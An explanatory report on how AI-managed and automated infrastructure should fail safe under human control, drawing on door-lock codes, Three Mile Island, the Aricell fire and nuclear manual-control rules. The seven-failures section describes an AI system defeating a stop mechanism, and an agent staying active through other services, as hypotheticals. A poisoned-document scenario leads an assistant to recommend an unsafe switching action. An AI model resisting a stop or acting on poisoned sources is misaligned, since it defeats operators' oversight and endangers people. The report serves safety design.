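# Human Control of Automated Facilities in an Emergency: How AI-Managed Infrastructure Should Fail Safe

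## What failing safe means and how a facility stops obeying its operators

Software runs much of the equipment in large buildings, factories, power grids and data centres. It opens valves, starts pumps, trips circuit breakers and holds temperatures steady, and on an ordinary day the staff mostly watch. Some of this software is now artificial intelligence (AI), which has learned from data how to predict or decide, whereas older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote.

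In an emergency this arrangement can go wrong in two ways. The automation can put the equipment into the wrong condition, for instance by shutting a valve that should stay open. Or the equipment can stop responding to the people entitled to command it. Both problems are older than AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the law on halting dangerous machinery back to the nineteenth century. In 1893, for example, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. A good deal of evidence about which arrangements work has since come from reactor accidents in Pennsylvania and at Fukushima, attacks on a Saudi petrochemical plant and on grid equipment in Ukraine and Poland, and the Facebook outage of 2021.

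### The layers of an automated facility

A plant that chills water to cool an office tower, for example, relies on systems arranged in layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors, which measure the water's temperature and pressure, and actuators, the motors that turn valves and drive pumps. Above these, a local controller, usually a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller, reads the sensors many times a second, compares the readings with a target and adjusts the valves. The next layer is the operators' displays, where staff see the readings, change a target or take over a pump by hand. Above that, site-wide systems handle scheduling and store past readings in a database called a historian. The top layer consists of the ordinary office networks used for email, billing and planning.

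Engineers commonly number these layers from 0 to 5, in a scheme called the Purdue model. The computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, roughly layers 0 to 3, are called operational technology, as distinct from office computing.

An operator's command has to travel down this stack from the screen, across a network, to the controller and then the motor, and evidence that it worked has to travel back up. The command can be lost at any step. The local controller can run without the upper layers, so if the screens go dark, it keeps working towards the last target it received. This is helpful if the target was sensible, but dangerous otherwise.

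Plants where a fault could kill people have a safety layer separate from the stack. Its main part is the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches whose only function is to bring the plant to a safe condition when a limit is crossed. The system has its own sensors and logic so that a fault in the everyday controls does not disable it as well. Perez describes it as one barrier in a series. An operator can respond to an alarm first, the automatic shutdown comes next, and relief valves and containment walls come last, so that each barrier covers failures the others may miss. Any such series is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that were supposed to be independent, such as a flood that reaches both the main and the spare generator.

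In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and several partner agencies issued joint guidance on where AI fits into these layers. The guidance lists both established and potential uses.

| Layer | Equipment | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Readings from the devices serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1. Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
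| 2. Local supervision | Operators' displays and control software | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3. Site-wide supervision | Historians, production systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5. Business networks | Office computing | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows and analyse plant data alongside office data |

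Language models are the technology behind chatbots. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools or equipment rather than only producing text. According to the agencies, both belong mainly to the office layers, while the AI nearer the machinery mostly makes predictions and gives advice that a person or a conventional controller then acts on. But a learned model inside a layer 1 controller can act on equipment directly, and one that helps to maintain a safe state does work close to that of the safety layer. Google has gone further and let a learning system run the cooling in its data centres.

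An AI system that only gives advice can also cause damage. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose staff consult an AI assistant during incidents. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant draws on, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired employee with little time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The review also warns of "shadow AI", the use of unapproved chatbots for troubleshooting, writing code or making decisions. Managers may therefore not know where AI influences their facility's operations.

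### Safe states and what equipment does when it fails

The safe state of a facility is the condition in which a given hazard can do the least harm, so it varies with the hazard. A car with smoke coming from the engine is safest stopped with the ignition off. If the same car is on a railway crossing with a train coming, the driver needs it to move.

Designers have to decide in advance what equipment will do when a fault or power cut leaves nobody able to control it. A fail-safe design puts the equipment into its safe state. In many gas hobs, for example, the flame heats a small sensor whose current holds the gas valve open. If the flame blows out, the current stops and a spring shuts the valve, without anyone having to notice and without outside power.

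A fail-secure design continues to protect against intruders when it fails. A home safe with an electronic keypad, for example, stays locked when its battery runs down, which inconveniences the owner but keeps the contents protected. A fail-safe lock does the opposite and releases when it loses power.

Some equipment must keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Engineers call such a design fail-operational. For example, a twin-engine airliner can keep flying and land with one engine. Fail-operational designs tend to cost more than the alternatives because they usually need a second engine, pump or power supply that can take over the work.

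Finally, a fail-as-is design leaves equipment in its last position or setting when it loses power or communication. For example, if a car's battery dies with an electric window half open, the window stays half open. Staying put can be the least bad choice for a valve that might do harm by either opening or closing. However, the condition of the plant after a blackout then depends on what was happening just before it.

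### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine with a single human action. The international standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode, except that it may not impair other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once someone has pressed the button, start commands have no effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

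Under the standard, the person at the button should also not have to consider what the stop will do, so the designer has to work that out beforehand, which is not always simple. Some machine tools, for example, hold the workpiece in place with an electromagnet. If the emergency stop cut power to the magnet along with everything else, the piece could come loose while still moving. ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep running through the stop.

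A companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories, which a robot maker's manual page, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, explains in plain terms:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately.
- Category 1: the machine first comes to a halt in an orderly, controlled way, and then loses power.
- Category 2: the machine halts under control and the power stays on.

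*Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the industrial supplier wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for an emergency shutdown but not category 2, which is for changing operating mode. Category 0 cuts power at once, so it depends on very little of the machine working, but a heavy arm or blade may coast on. Category 1 avoids this by bringing the machine to a controlled halt, which takes a second or two and requires the controller to work properly throughout. That may not be possible if somebody pressed the button because the controller was faulty.

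ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. Large chemical plants pose a similar problem because, as Perez explains, a refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in mid-reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. Simply cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, so staff and automatic systems have to shut the plant down in a set order.

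The need for skill then affects who may order a shutdown. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while the worker who first sees the danger has only a right to refuse work that threatens death or serious injury. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a refinery standard that lets any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and guarantees the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. On railways, drivers and controllers also have to coordinate, because halting one train affects the trains behind it. Power grids need similar coordination because shutting down one part can affect others.

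### Two accidents on one escalator

Escalators have none of these difficulties. The hazard is visible, anyone can press the stop button without training or permission, and stopping is normally safe. Even so, an escalator can keep running in an emergency because no one presses the button.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station on the MBTA, the Boston area's transit system. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about twelve people walked past before somebody called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Perez puts the call at about 20 minutes and adds that two passers-by pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a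 transit employee did at 5:21, more than twenty minutes after the fall. McCluskey died ten days later.

The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could use the stop buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that this time the person just ahead of her pressed the button. Perez, citing local press reports, puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman injured her hand.

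The useful measure here is time to harm, the interval between a fault and the damage it causes if no person or device intervenes. For a man with cloth tightening round his neck, that interval is minutes. Intervention after two minutes was soon enough for the woman in July, but twenty minutes was too long for McCluskey. The machine, the button and the public's right to press it were the same both times, so the difference lay with the people nearby. The campaign may well have helped, but the July rescuer was also closer, on the escalator and a step or so from the accident, whereas the February riders were passing on a parallel staircase. One pair of accidents is not enough to separate the two explanations.

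Publicizing a stop button also carries risks. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The escalators had a gentler "glide stop", which halted the steps within 60 inches, but it was only for non-emergencies. The authority ordered prominent signs for the buttons after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

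### Seven ways a legitimate command can fail

Nobody gave the command during those twenty minutes at Davis station. Larger facilities usually have trained staff on hand to give it, and the more common worry there is that an authorized person gives a command and the equipment does something else. This can happen in seven main ways.

1. **No power.** The command arrives at a motor that has no electricity to turn the valve. Screens, controllers and network equipment need electricity as well, so a blackout is a classic common-cause failure. What the equipment does next is whatever its designer chose: it moves to its safe state, stays locked, switches to a backup or freezes where it is.

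2. **No communication link.** The equipment has power, but the network between it and the control room is down. Operators then suffer loss of control, meaning that their legitimate commands no longer reach the equipment or no longer take effect. They often suffer loss of view too: they can no longer see the true state of the equipment. Loss of view is dangerous even by itself, since an operator with working controls and a false reading may confidently do the wrong thing. The usual remedy is to send someone to the site, which takes time that the emergency may not allow.

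3. **No valid credentials or physical access.** The system would accept the command from somebody else, or from somewhere else. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The oven has no button that anyone present can press. In a plant the same problem can take the form of an expired password, a login server that is itself out of action, or a locked equipment room.

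4. **Automation that reverses the command.** The command works, and then the automation undoes it. A householder switches off the heating on a freezing night, and the frost protection turns it on again. A manual override, a control by which a person replaces the automation's command with their own, is supposed to prevent this, but it does so only if it really takes the automation out of action. Reversal is not always a fault. Perez points to certified flight-control systems that can overrule pilots, on the reasoning that the machine is sometimes the safer judge.

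5. **An interlock that refuses it by design.** An interlock blocks a command unless some condition holds. A microwave oven will not start with its door open, and a machine that meets ISO 13850 will not restart until someone has reset the emergency stop. Here the command never takes effect at all, whereas automation that reverses a command lets it through first. Interlocks prevent a great many accidents. They cause trouble when an emergency arises that the designer did not foresee and the blocked action is the one the operators need.

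6. **An attacker in the path.** Someone who has broken into the network can block commands, alter them or issue others. The same person can falsify the readings that travel back up, so that the screen shows a closed valve when the valve is open. Attackers can also bring about other failures on this list, by changing passwords or wrecking communication equipment, and operators may at first mistake the attack for an ordinary breakdown.

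7. **An AI system that does not comply.** The command reaches the AI system intact, and the system carries on regardless. It may have misread the instruction, or drifted away from its task one plausible step at a time. It may also work against the stop. A train resists braking only through its momentum, Perez observes, but a capable enough AI agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism.

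How serious the seventh failure is depends on whether the stop works through the AI or bypasses it. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the conventional program that turns that output into action using whatever accounts and permissions the program has. If people can revoke those permissions or cut the connection to the equipment, they can halt the system whatever the model produces. Asking the AI to stop offers no such assurance. If an agent works through several services at once, cutting one connection may leave it active through another.

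One cause of lost control can trigger another, and the remedy for the first may not fix the second. A power cut can take down the network, and with it the server that checks passwords, so an engineer who arrives with a spare generator still cannot log in.

Perez has some evidence on which obstacles are common. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases Perez retained, the system was not stopped. Where a stop was possible but absent, the reason varied with the system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously, the means were mostly missing. The cases cover AI harms of every kind, so the figures are only a loose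 guide to plants and grids. But they suggest that giving someone the authority to stop physical equipment will often not be enough, because the equipment has no built-in means of stopping it.

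## Electric door locks: unlocked or locked when the power fails

People can usually overrule a door's automation with the handle on the inside. Many doors in offices, hospitals and factories now have electric locks, and software controls which cards open them and when. People inside must be able to get out in a fire, but outsiders should not be able to walk in every time the power fails. Building codes resolve most of this conflict by treating the two sides of the door separately.

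### What each lock does without power

The simplest electric lock is the electromagnetic lock. iDigHardware, a website on door hardware and building codes by the specialist Lori Greene, describes it as an electromagnet on the frame and a steel plate on the door. Current holds the two together, and the door unlocks when the current stops, so electromagnetic locks are always fail-safe. The drawback is that turning a handle does not by itself release the magnet, so a person inside also depends on something to switch off the current, such as a switch inside a push bar or a sensor that detects someone approaching.

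On an ordinary door, a spring-loaded latch sticks out of the door's edge and catches in a metal plate on the frame, called the strike. An electric strike has a movable part, the keeper, which blocks the latch when fixed in place. When the keeper is free, someone outside can pull the door open with the latch still sticking out. A fail-secure strike needs power to free the keeper, while a fail-safe strike needs power to hold it in place. With either type, the inside handle still opens the door because it pulls the latch back.

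An electrified lever lock controls the outside lever rather than the strike. That lever turns only when the lock has power in the fail-secure version, and only when the power is off in the fail-safe version. In both versions, the latch stays extended until somebody turns a lever, and on most models the inside lever always turns.

For most doors, "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe how a power failure affects people trying to get in. Inspectors often ask how people leave through a fail-secure door during a power cut. They push the bar as usual, according to iDigHardware. The main exceptions are electromagnetic locks, a few special arrangements that delay or control exit, and locks that need a key on both sides.

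Fail-secure locks are more common, largely for security. They also tend to use less electricity, because a fail-safe lock draws current the whole time it is locked.

### When a lock may keep people in

The International Building Code (IBC), a model code that US states and cities adopt and amend, requires, with few exceptions, that a person be able to unlatch an exit door in one motion, without a key, special knowledge or effort. The handle or bar must be between 34 and 48 inches above the floor, and most doors must open without a tight grip or a twist of the wrist.

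According to iDigHardware, most doors are not allowed to stay locked against people leaving, even if the fire alarm unlocks them, though many people believe otherwise. One likely reason is that people may need to get out before the alarm sounds, or because of a gas leak or an attacker, which the fire alarm may never detect. One reader of the site described a high school with magnetic locks on every outside door. The locks released when the fire alarm sounded or the power failed, but at other times only a few doors could be opened from the inside, using a key switch or card reader. Greene called this arrangement "absolutely terrifying". The reader had heard that the local authority approved it.

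The code does let electronics hold people back in some places, under conditions:

- **Delayed exit doors.** The door opens 15 seconds after someone tries to leave, or 30 seconds if the local authority agrees. A fire alarm or power failure must end the delay at once.
- **Locked hospital units.** Where patients need containment for their own safety or for security, the doors may stay locked indefinitely, but clinical staff must be able to open them for an evacuation. The model codes also require automatic release in an emergency, with exceptions for behavioural health units and for areas with systems against infant abduction.
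- **Lift lobbies.** The 2024 IBC allows a fail-safe lock between a lift lobby and the offices beside it. The lobby must have a two-way communication device, so that a person stuck there can call for help.

Prisons have separate rules, which assume that occupants will stay in the building during a fire and that the building must protect them there.

Stairwells raise the opposite problem, of getting back in. Anyone can walk from a floor into the stair, but the doors leading back onto the floors may be locked for security. If smoke blocks the stair lower down, people need to leave it and find another way out. Under the 2024 IBC, the electric locks on these re-entry doors must release on any one of three conditions:

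1. a signal from the building's fire command center, if it has one, or from emergency personnel at a single location inside the main entrance;
2. a fire alarm in an area that the stairwell serves;
3. a power failure affecting the lock or the locking system.

Stair doors are usually fire doors, which have to stay latched to hold back flames and smoke. NFPA 80, the US standard for fire doors, therefore requires any electric strike on one to be fail-secure. A fail-safe strike would release the latch in a power cut, and the door could then swing open. A fail-safe lever lock unlocks the door but keeps it latched. Cutting the power frees the lever on the stair side, and the latch stays in the frame until somebody turns the lever.

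A magnetic lock may still have power when the sensor that is supposed to release it does not. One reader of iDigHardware had seen this fault a number of times. The IBC requires such a lock to open if the sensor loses power too. Greene calls the use of backup batteries a grey area. The reader who reported the sensor fault fits locks with four to eight hours of reserve power, and has had conflicting judgements from officials in different states on what counts as losing power. Another reader reported that Chicago does not allow backup power for magnetic locks at all. With a battery fitted, a lock that should open in a blackout may stay shut for hours, and people inside then depend on the lock's other release mechanisms.

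### Four doors under one software system

Suppose a hospital runs all its doors from a central server. The lobby entrance has a magnetic lock with a sensor and an exit button. The stair has fail-safe lever locks on the re-entry side. The server room has a fail-secure lever lock with an ordinary handle inside. A ward for patients with dementia has a fail-safe lock that also controls the way out. Each door has a small controller that can run without the server. The fire alarm, the exit button and a staff switch on the ward cut power to the locks directly.

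Building codes determine most of what happens when the power fails or a fire alarm goes off. If the network fails or the server sends a wrong command, the result depends on the wiring just described, and would be the same whether the server ran fixed rules or an AI model.

| Door | Power loss | Fire alarm | Network loss | Wrong software command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | Unlocks in both directions | Unlocks in both directions | Sensor and button still let people out; cards work if the controller has stored them | "Lock": the exit button still works. "Unlock": anyone can walk in |
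| Stair | People can return to the floors; the latch holds | Same as power loss | Re-entry lock keeps its setting; the alarm still releases it | "Lock": no re-entry until the alarm or a power cut, but the way down is open. "Unlock": people can move between floors |
| Server room | Locked outside; the handle works inside | No change | Locked outside; cards may fail, a key works | "Lock": staff cannot get in, but nobody is trapped. "Unlock": the equipment is exposed |
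| Ward | Unlocks; staff must watch the patients | Unlocks; staff must watch the patients | The staff switch works; remote release may not | "Lock": people inside need the staff switch, the alarm or a power cut. "Unlock": patients can wander out |

A button wired to cut the magnet's current unlocks the lobby door no matter what the server is doing. If the button only sent the server a request to open the door, a network fault or a wrong command could trap people inside, even though the lock is fail-safe.

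In the server room, the risk is that a locked door keeps out people who need to get in. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, says that doors to high-value or hazardous areas should generally be fail-secure, while still meeting the rules on exit. Firefighters can get through with tools, or with a key or card from a secure box outside. Engineers may have a harder time if the fault they have come to repair has also disabled the card readers, and Facebook's engineers had difficulty getting at their own equipment in 2021. A mechanical key works without the card readers, as long as staff can find it.

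The bulletin also mentions high-security rooms where people may have to scan a credential to get out. Like a patient on the locked ward, someone in such a room depends on electronics to leave, but there may be no nurse nearby to open the door.

On the ward, a wrong command could trap people because the door has no handle that opens it freely from inside. The codes compensate by requiring several ways to release the lock, but these protect against a fault only if they work independently. If the staff switch, the remote release and the alarm signal all went through the same server, its failure would disable all three (a common-cause failure), and cutting power to the lock would be the last resort.

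### The Aricell fire

On the morning of 24 June 2024, a lithium battery exploded on the second floor of an Aricell battery factory in Hwaseong, South Korea. The fire killed 23 workers, 17 of them Chinese nationals, and injured nine. According to early reports, two staircases were unlocked, which made it seem that the workers could have walked out.

Police and labour officials presented the results of their investigation that August. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment and Police Hold Joint Briefing on Investigation Results* (2024), workers had to pass through three doors to reach the second floor's emergency exit, some of which opened against the direction of escape. The company had given no evacuation training when it hired workers or changed their tasks. Investigators estimated that workers had 37 seconds to escape after the explosion. All 23 victims died about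 20 metres short of the exit door.

The evidence about a card or fingerprint lock is less direct. *1차보고서* (2024), the first report by 아리셀대책위 진상규명재발방지팀, the investigation team of a committee campaigning for the victims, says police stated at the August briefing that workers needed a fingerprint and an ID card to reach the exit, and that non-regular workers had no card. Elsewhere, the report says either a card or a registered fingerprint would open the door. Another way out needed no card but was close to where the fire started. The Sun's *South Korea jails battery CEO for 15 years over deadly factory fire* (2025) adds that the exit route lay in an area normally off-limits to agency workers.

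Many of the workers therefore probably had no credential to open the exit. This does not establish that the lock killed them, because they died well short of the exit. According to the campaigners' own account, workers did not know where it was, and tried to fight the fire and move boxes of batteries instead of leaving. A door that opened without a credential would have helped only those who knew to head for it.

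The courts did not settle the question of the lock either. A district court sentenced Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, a senior executive, to 15 years in prison each. In April 2026 an appeals court cut the father's term to four years and the son's to seven. Jung (2026) reports in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* that partitions and a temporary wall stood between the exit and the work area where 21 of the victims lay. Even so, the appeals court acquitted the son on the charges about emergency exits and passageways. It read the regulations as requiring an exit for each building, not each floor, so one on the first floor was enough. It also found no clear legal basis for a duty to provide emergency passageways. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place on 20 October 2026. The son's conviction for negligence resulting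 in death and injury also stood, but it rested on other grounds.

The American wording about keys, special knowledge and effort is useful here because it judges an exit by what the person trying to leave needs to open it. A card or a fingerprint counts as a key. An unfamiliar route through three doors takes special knowledge, and a newly hired agency worker is among the least likely to have either. Workers at Aricell also had almost no time to find someone who had them. Even a permitted 30-second exit delay would have used up most of the 37 seconds if no alarm had cut it short.

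In a building run by software, the way out must not depend on power, network, credentials or software. An ordinary inside handle meets this requirement, as long as the route to the door is also open. Where a door has to control exit, as on the ward, the people inside must still have a way to get it open if any of these is lost.

### Forced entry and false alarms

Security designers seriously object to applying this rule by making every lock fail-safe, because the building would then open to anyone whenever the power failed or the fire alarm sounded. Most intruders can set off an alarm. Writing on iDigHardware, Greene warns that a security breach can be extremely dangerous for the occupants, as well as risking loss or damage, and is not willing to take on that liability. NIH likewise recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, except where people need to get in quickly in an emergency.

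This is a good argument against unlocking the outside of every door, but it isn't a reason to lock the inside. A fail-secure lock with an inside handle that always opens the door keeps intruders out during a false alarm and still lets everyone leave. In the hospital example, the lobby is exposed mainly because its designer chose a magnetic lock, and a fail-secure lever lock would secure it without trapping anyone.

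Some security risk remains at the stair and the ward. A false alarm lets a person already in the stairwell onto other floors. The codes do not require the street door to the stair to unlock from the outside, however, so an intruder cannot get in that way by pulling an alarm. On the ward, staff have to stand at the door until it locks again. Delayed exit doors have a similar weakness, because a thief who sets off the alarm also cancels the delay. The codes allow this risk because the lock cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real one.

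## Three Mile Island: operators who overrode a correct automatic response

Building codes let the handle of an exit door override its electronics because a person pushing on the door is almost always right to want it open. People running a complicated plant can be wrong about what to do. Early on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling water, and its automatic protection responded correctly. The operators, who had working controls and full authority over that protection, cut back most of it, and the reactor core overheated.

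### The first hours of 28 March 1979

A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny later reconstructed the accident almost second by second. The reactor heated water in a sealed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, the loop passed its heat to a separate supply of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. The loop was connected to a tank, the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it. Operators judged how full the loop was by the water level in this tank.

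At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air system that operated some of the valves. The same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before. The reactor's cooling loop could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel kept producing about 6 percent as much heat as before, so the core still needed water.

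The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve had gone off, which was the command to close, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that two large pumps automatically began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. This was high pressure injection, part of the emergency cooling system. About two and a half minutes later, an operator named Edward Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

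Frederick did this because the water level in the pressurizer was rising quickly. Operators had learned never to let the loop fill completely, or "go solid", because that would make its pressure hard to control and could damage equipment. At first the level rose because the pumps were adding water faster than it leaked out and the water was expanding as it heated. About five and a half minutes in, however, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid water from the reactor up into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore read high while the reactor was losing water. The operators responded by draining more water through another pipe. In the first 100 minutes, the loop lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity.

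The control room had other evidence of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe often ran at nearly 200°F because of a small existing leak, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, put the high reading down to leftover heat. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, an operator, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The crew also had to work out why no emergency water was reaching the steam generators. Two valves were closed, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. Faust opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

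Shortly after five, the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving steam as well as water. Fearing damage to the pumps and pipes, the operators had shut down all four pumps by 5:41. Stopping was the safe state for the pumps, but according to *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it led to fuel damage in the core because steam in the loop prevented water from circulating without the pumps.

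At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, which had lasted two hours and 22 minutes. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had asked about that valve by telephone, but it is unclear whether the question led them to close it. Frederick gave two other explanations: a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, and the crew could think of nothing else to try. The operators did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and then they kept it on for only 18 minutes. By that time as much as two-thirds of the core had been above the water, and parts of it had reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more, according to later calculations.

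### Whether the operators had too much authority

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps running. This finding is strong evidence against unlimited human authority. The operators' commands worked immediately, so a faster or more reliable manual override would not have helped.

The four operators on duty were not reckless. All held NRC licences, and the commission blamed their training for part of what went wrong. A better indicator light and better training would have helped, but designers cannot foresee every misleading instrument. Restricting operators' authority to switch off emergency cooling protects the core even when nobody in the control room has worked out what is wrong.

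The automation also had limits. It could replace lost water but did not close the backup valve, so the leak continued until a person closed it. The accident is a good reason to stop people from cancelling automatic protection, though it gives little support for keeping them away from the controls altogether.

### Rules against cancelling protection

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's bulletin told owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions. If low pressure had started the injection pumps, they had to stay on until the plant met one of two conditions:

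1. Both pumps of a separate low-pressure injection system were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
2. High pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators then stopped the pumps and could not maintain this margin, they had to restart them.

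The temperature condition would have caught the mistake at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's preliminary chronology, the loop was at its boiling point from about 20 minutes to an hour into the accident. The margin was zero, so the operators would have had to keep the pumps on, however high the pressurizer level was. The bulletin also told operators not to rely on that level alone.

A rule with no exceptions could cause a different accident, since cold water at high pressure can crack a hot steel reactor vessel. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), issued on 21 April, therefore let operators override a safety system if its continued operation would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the vessel. This exception relies on the operators' judgement, which had failed in March, but the bulletin tied it to the vessel's pressure and temperature limits.

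These were instructions to staff, who could still physically turn the pumps off. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants the equipment to prevent operators from doing so. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), says operators should be unable to disable or reduce a working safety system during the first 30 minutes, as long as a protection signal still calls for it. They can start safety systems themselves, and if one fails to work properly, the design must let them restore it.

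In a plant built this way, Frederick could not have cut back the injection after four and a half minutes. The pumps had started when the pressure fell to 1,600 pounds per square inch, and an hour into the accident it was still only about 1,015, according to the NRC's chronology.

### How long a plant must manage without its operators

A safety analysis is a calculation, done before a plant runs, of whether it would survive a given fault. ONR expects designers not to count on any operator action in this analysis until about 30 minutes after the operators learn that a safety system is needed. Faults that need a faster response should trigger protection automatically. Operators may act sooner, but the plant must be safe even if they don't.

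Suppose an alarm sounds at noon and a pump must be running by 12:50. Analysts estimate that the crew needs 20 minutes to understand the fault and five minutes to start the pump. They may assume that the crew begins work on the pump at 12:30, not 12:20, and finishes at 12:35, which leaves a margin of 15 minutes. If understanding the fault takes 40 minutes, they assume a 12:40 start. If someone has to walk to a valve elsewhere on the site, they add time for instructions and travel.

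WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, also uses 30 minutes for reactors but counts from the start of the fault, so operators have less time if the alarm comes late. The International Atomic Energy Agency's examples of suitable minimums are 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR admits that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers give safety systems enough capacity, such as cooling water, to last until people can take over. It rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what has happened.

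That is why ONR accepts shorter times for simpler jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already controlling the load, can see what has gone wrong, and always responds by stopping. The time people need depends largely on how hard the fault is to diagnose, and even a very dangerous machine may have a simple emergency response.

The United States has taken a less uniform approach. The NRC considered setting its own time criterion and roughly calculated the benefits, according to its *Item B-17*. It assumed that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and trained operators about once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The agency called the uncertainties very large. It closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement, judging that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-specific risk studies had dealt with it. An industry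 standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), sets out how a plant should calculate and validate the time for its own time-limited actions.

A delay alone would probably not have been enough at Three Mile Island. The crew still misunderstood the problem after two hours and could have made the same mistake once a 30-minute restriction ended. The NRC's temperature condition offers better protection here because it lasts as long as the danger does.

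### Manual controls that bypass the software

Automatic protection can also fail to start. Reactors have several copies of important safety equipment, so one can break without disabling the rest. But if every copy runs the same software, a single programming error can disable them all, which is called a common-cause failure. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for staff who review digital safety systems, testing can miss such an error, which then stays hidden until unusual conditions trigger it. Engineers cannot fully test most of these systems because they can fail in too many ways. This problem is likely to be worse for an AI controller, which has no written rules to check.

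In 1993 the Commission approved, with changes, staff proposal SECY-93-087, which required displays and controls in the main control room that let operators start critical safety functions by hand if the digital system fails. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022; SECY-22-0076) lists five such functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, sealing off the containment building, and keeping that building intact.

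The manual controls have to be independent of the digital safety system. Normally, the safety computer reads the sensors, decides whether to start a pump, and sends the command. A manual switch should connect after the computer, so that its signal reaches the pump even if the computer has failed. A switch that only sent a request to the computer would fail with it, like an exit button that depends on a building's door server.

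The displays must be independent for a similar reason. Operators with a working switch and a false reading could repeat the mistake made at Three Mile Island. Each control must also operate a whole system, so that staff do not need to start each pump and open each valve separately.

The manual controls are only partly independent of the automatic system. The NRC requires that the same fault be unlikely to affect both, so the manual controls may contain software of their own. They may also operate the same pumps as the automatic system, in which case they can't help if those pumps fail. NRC reviewers also check that operators can carry out the manual actions reliably and in time, with written procedures and training.

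In 2022 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to let plants use risk estimates to argue for exceptions to the manual-control requirement. NRC staff were willing to accept such arguments about automatic backups. Under the current guidance, a common-cause failure does not count as significant if it adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than one in ten million to that of a large early release of radioactivity. But Dorman, then the agency's executive director for operations, opposed the same flexibility for manual controls because, without them, operators could not run the critical functions after a software failure. He also said there was too little experience to estimate how often such failures occur.

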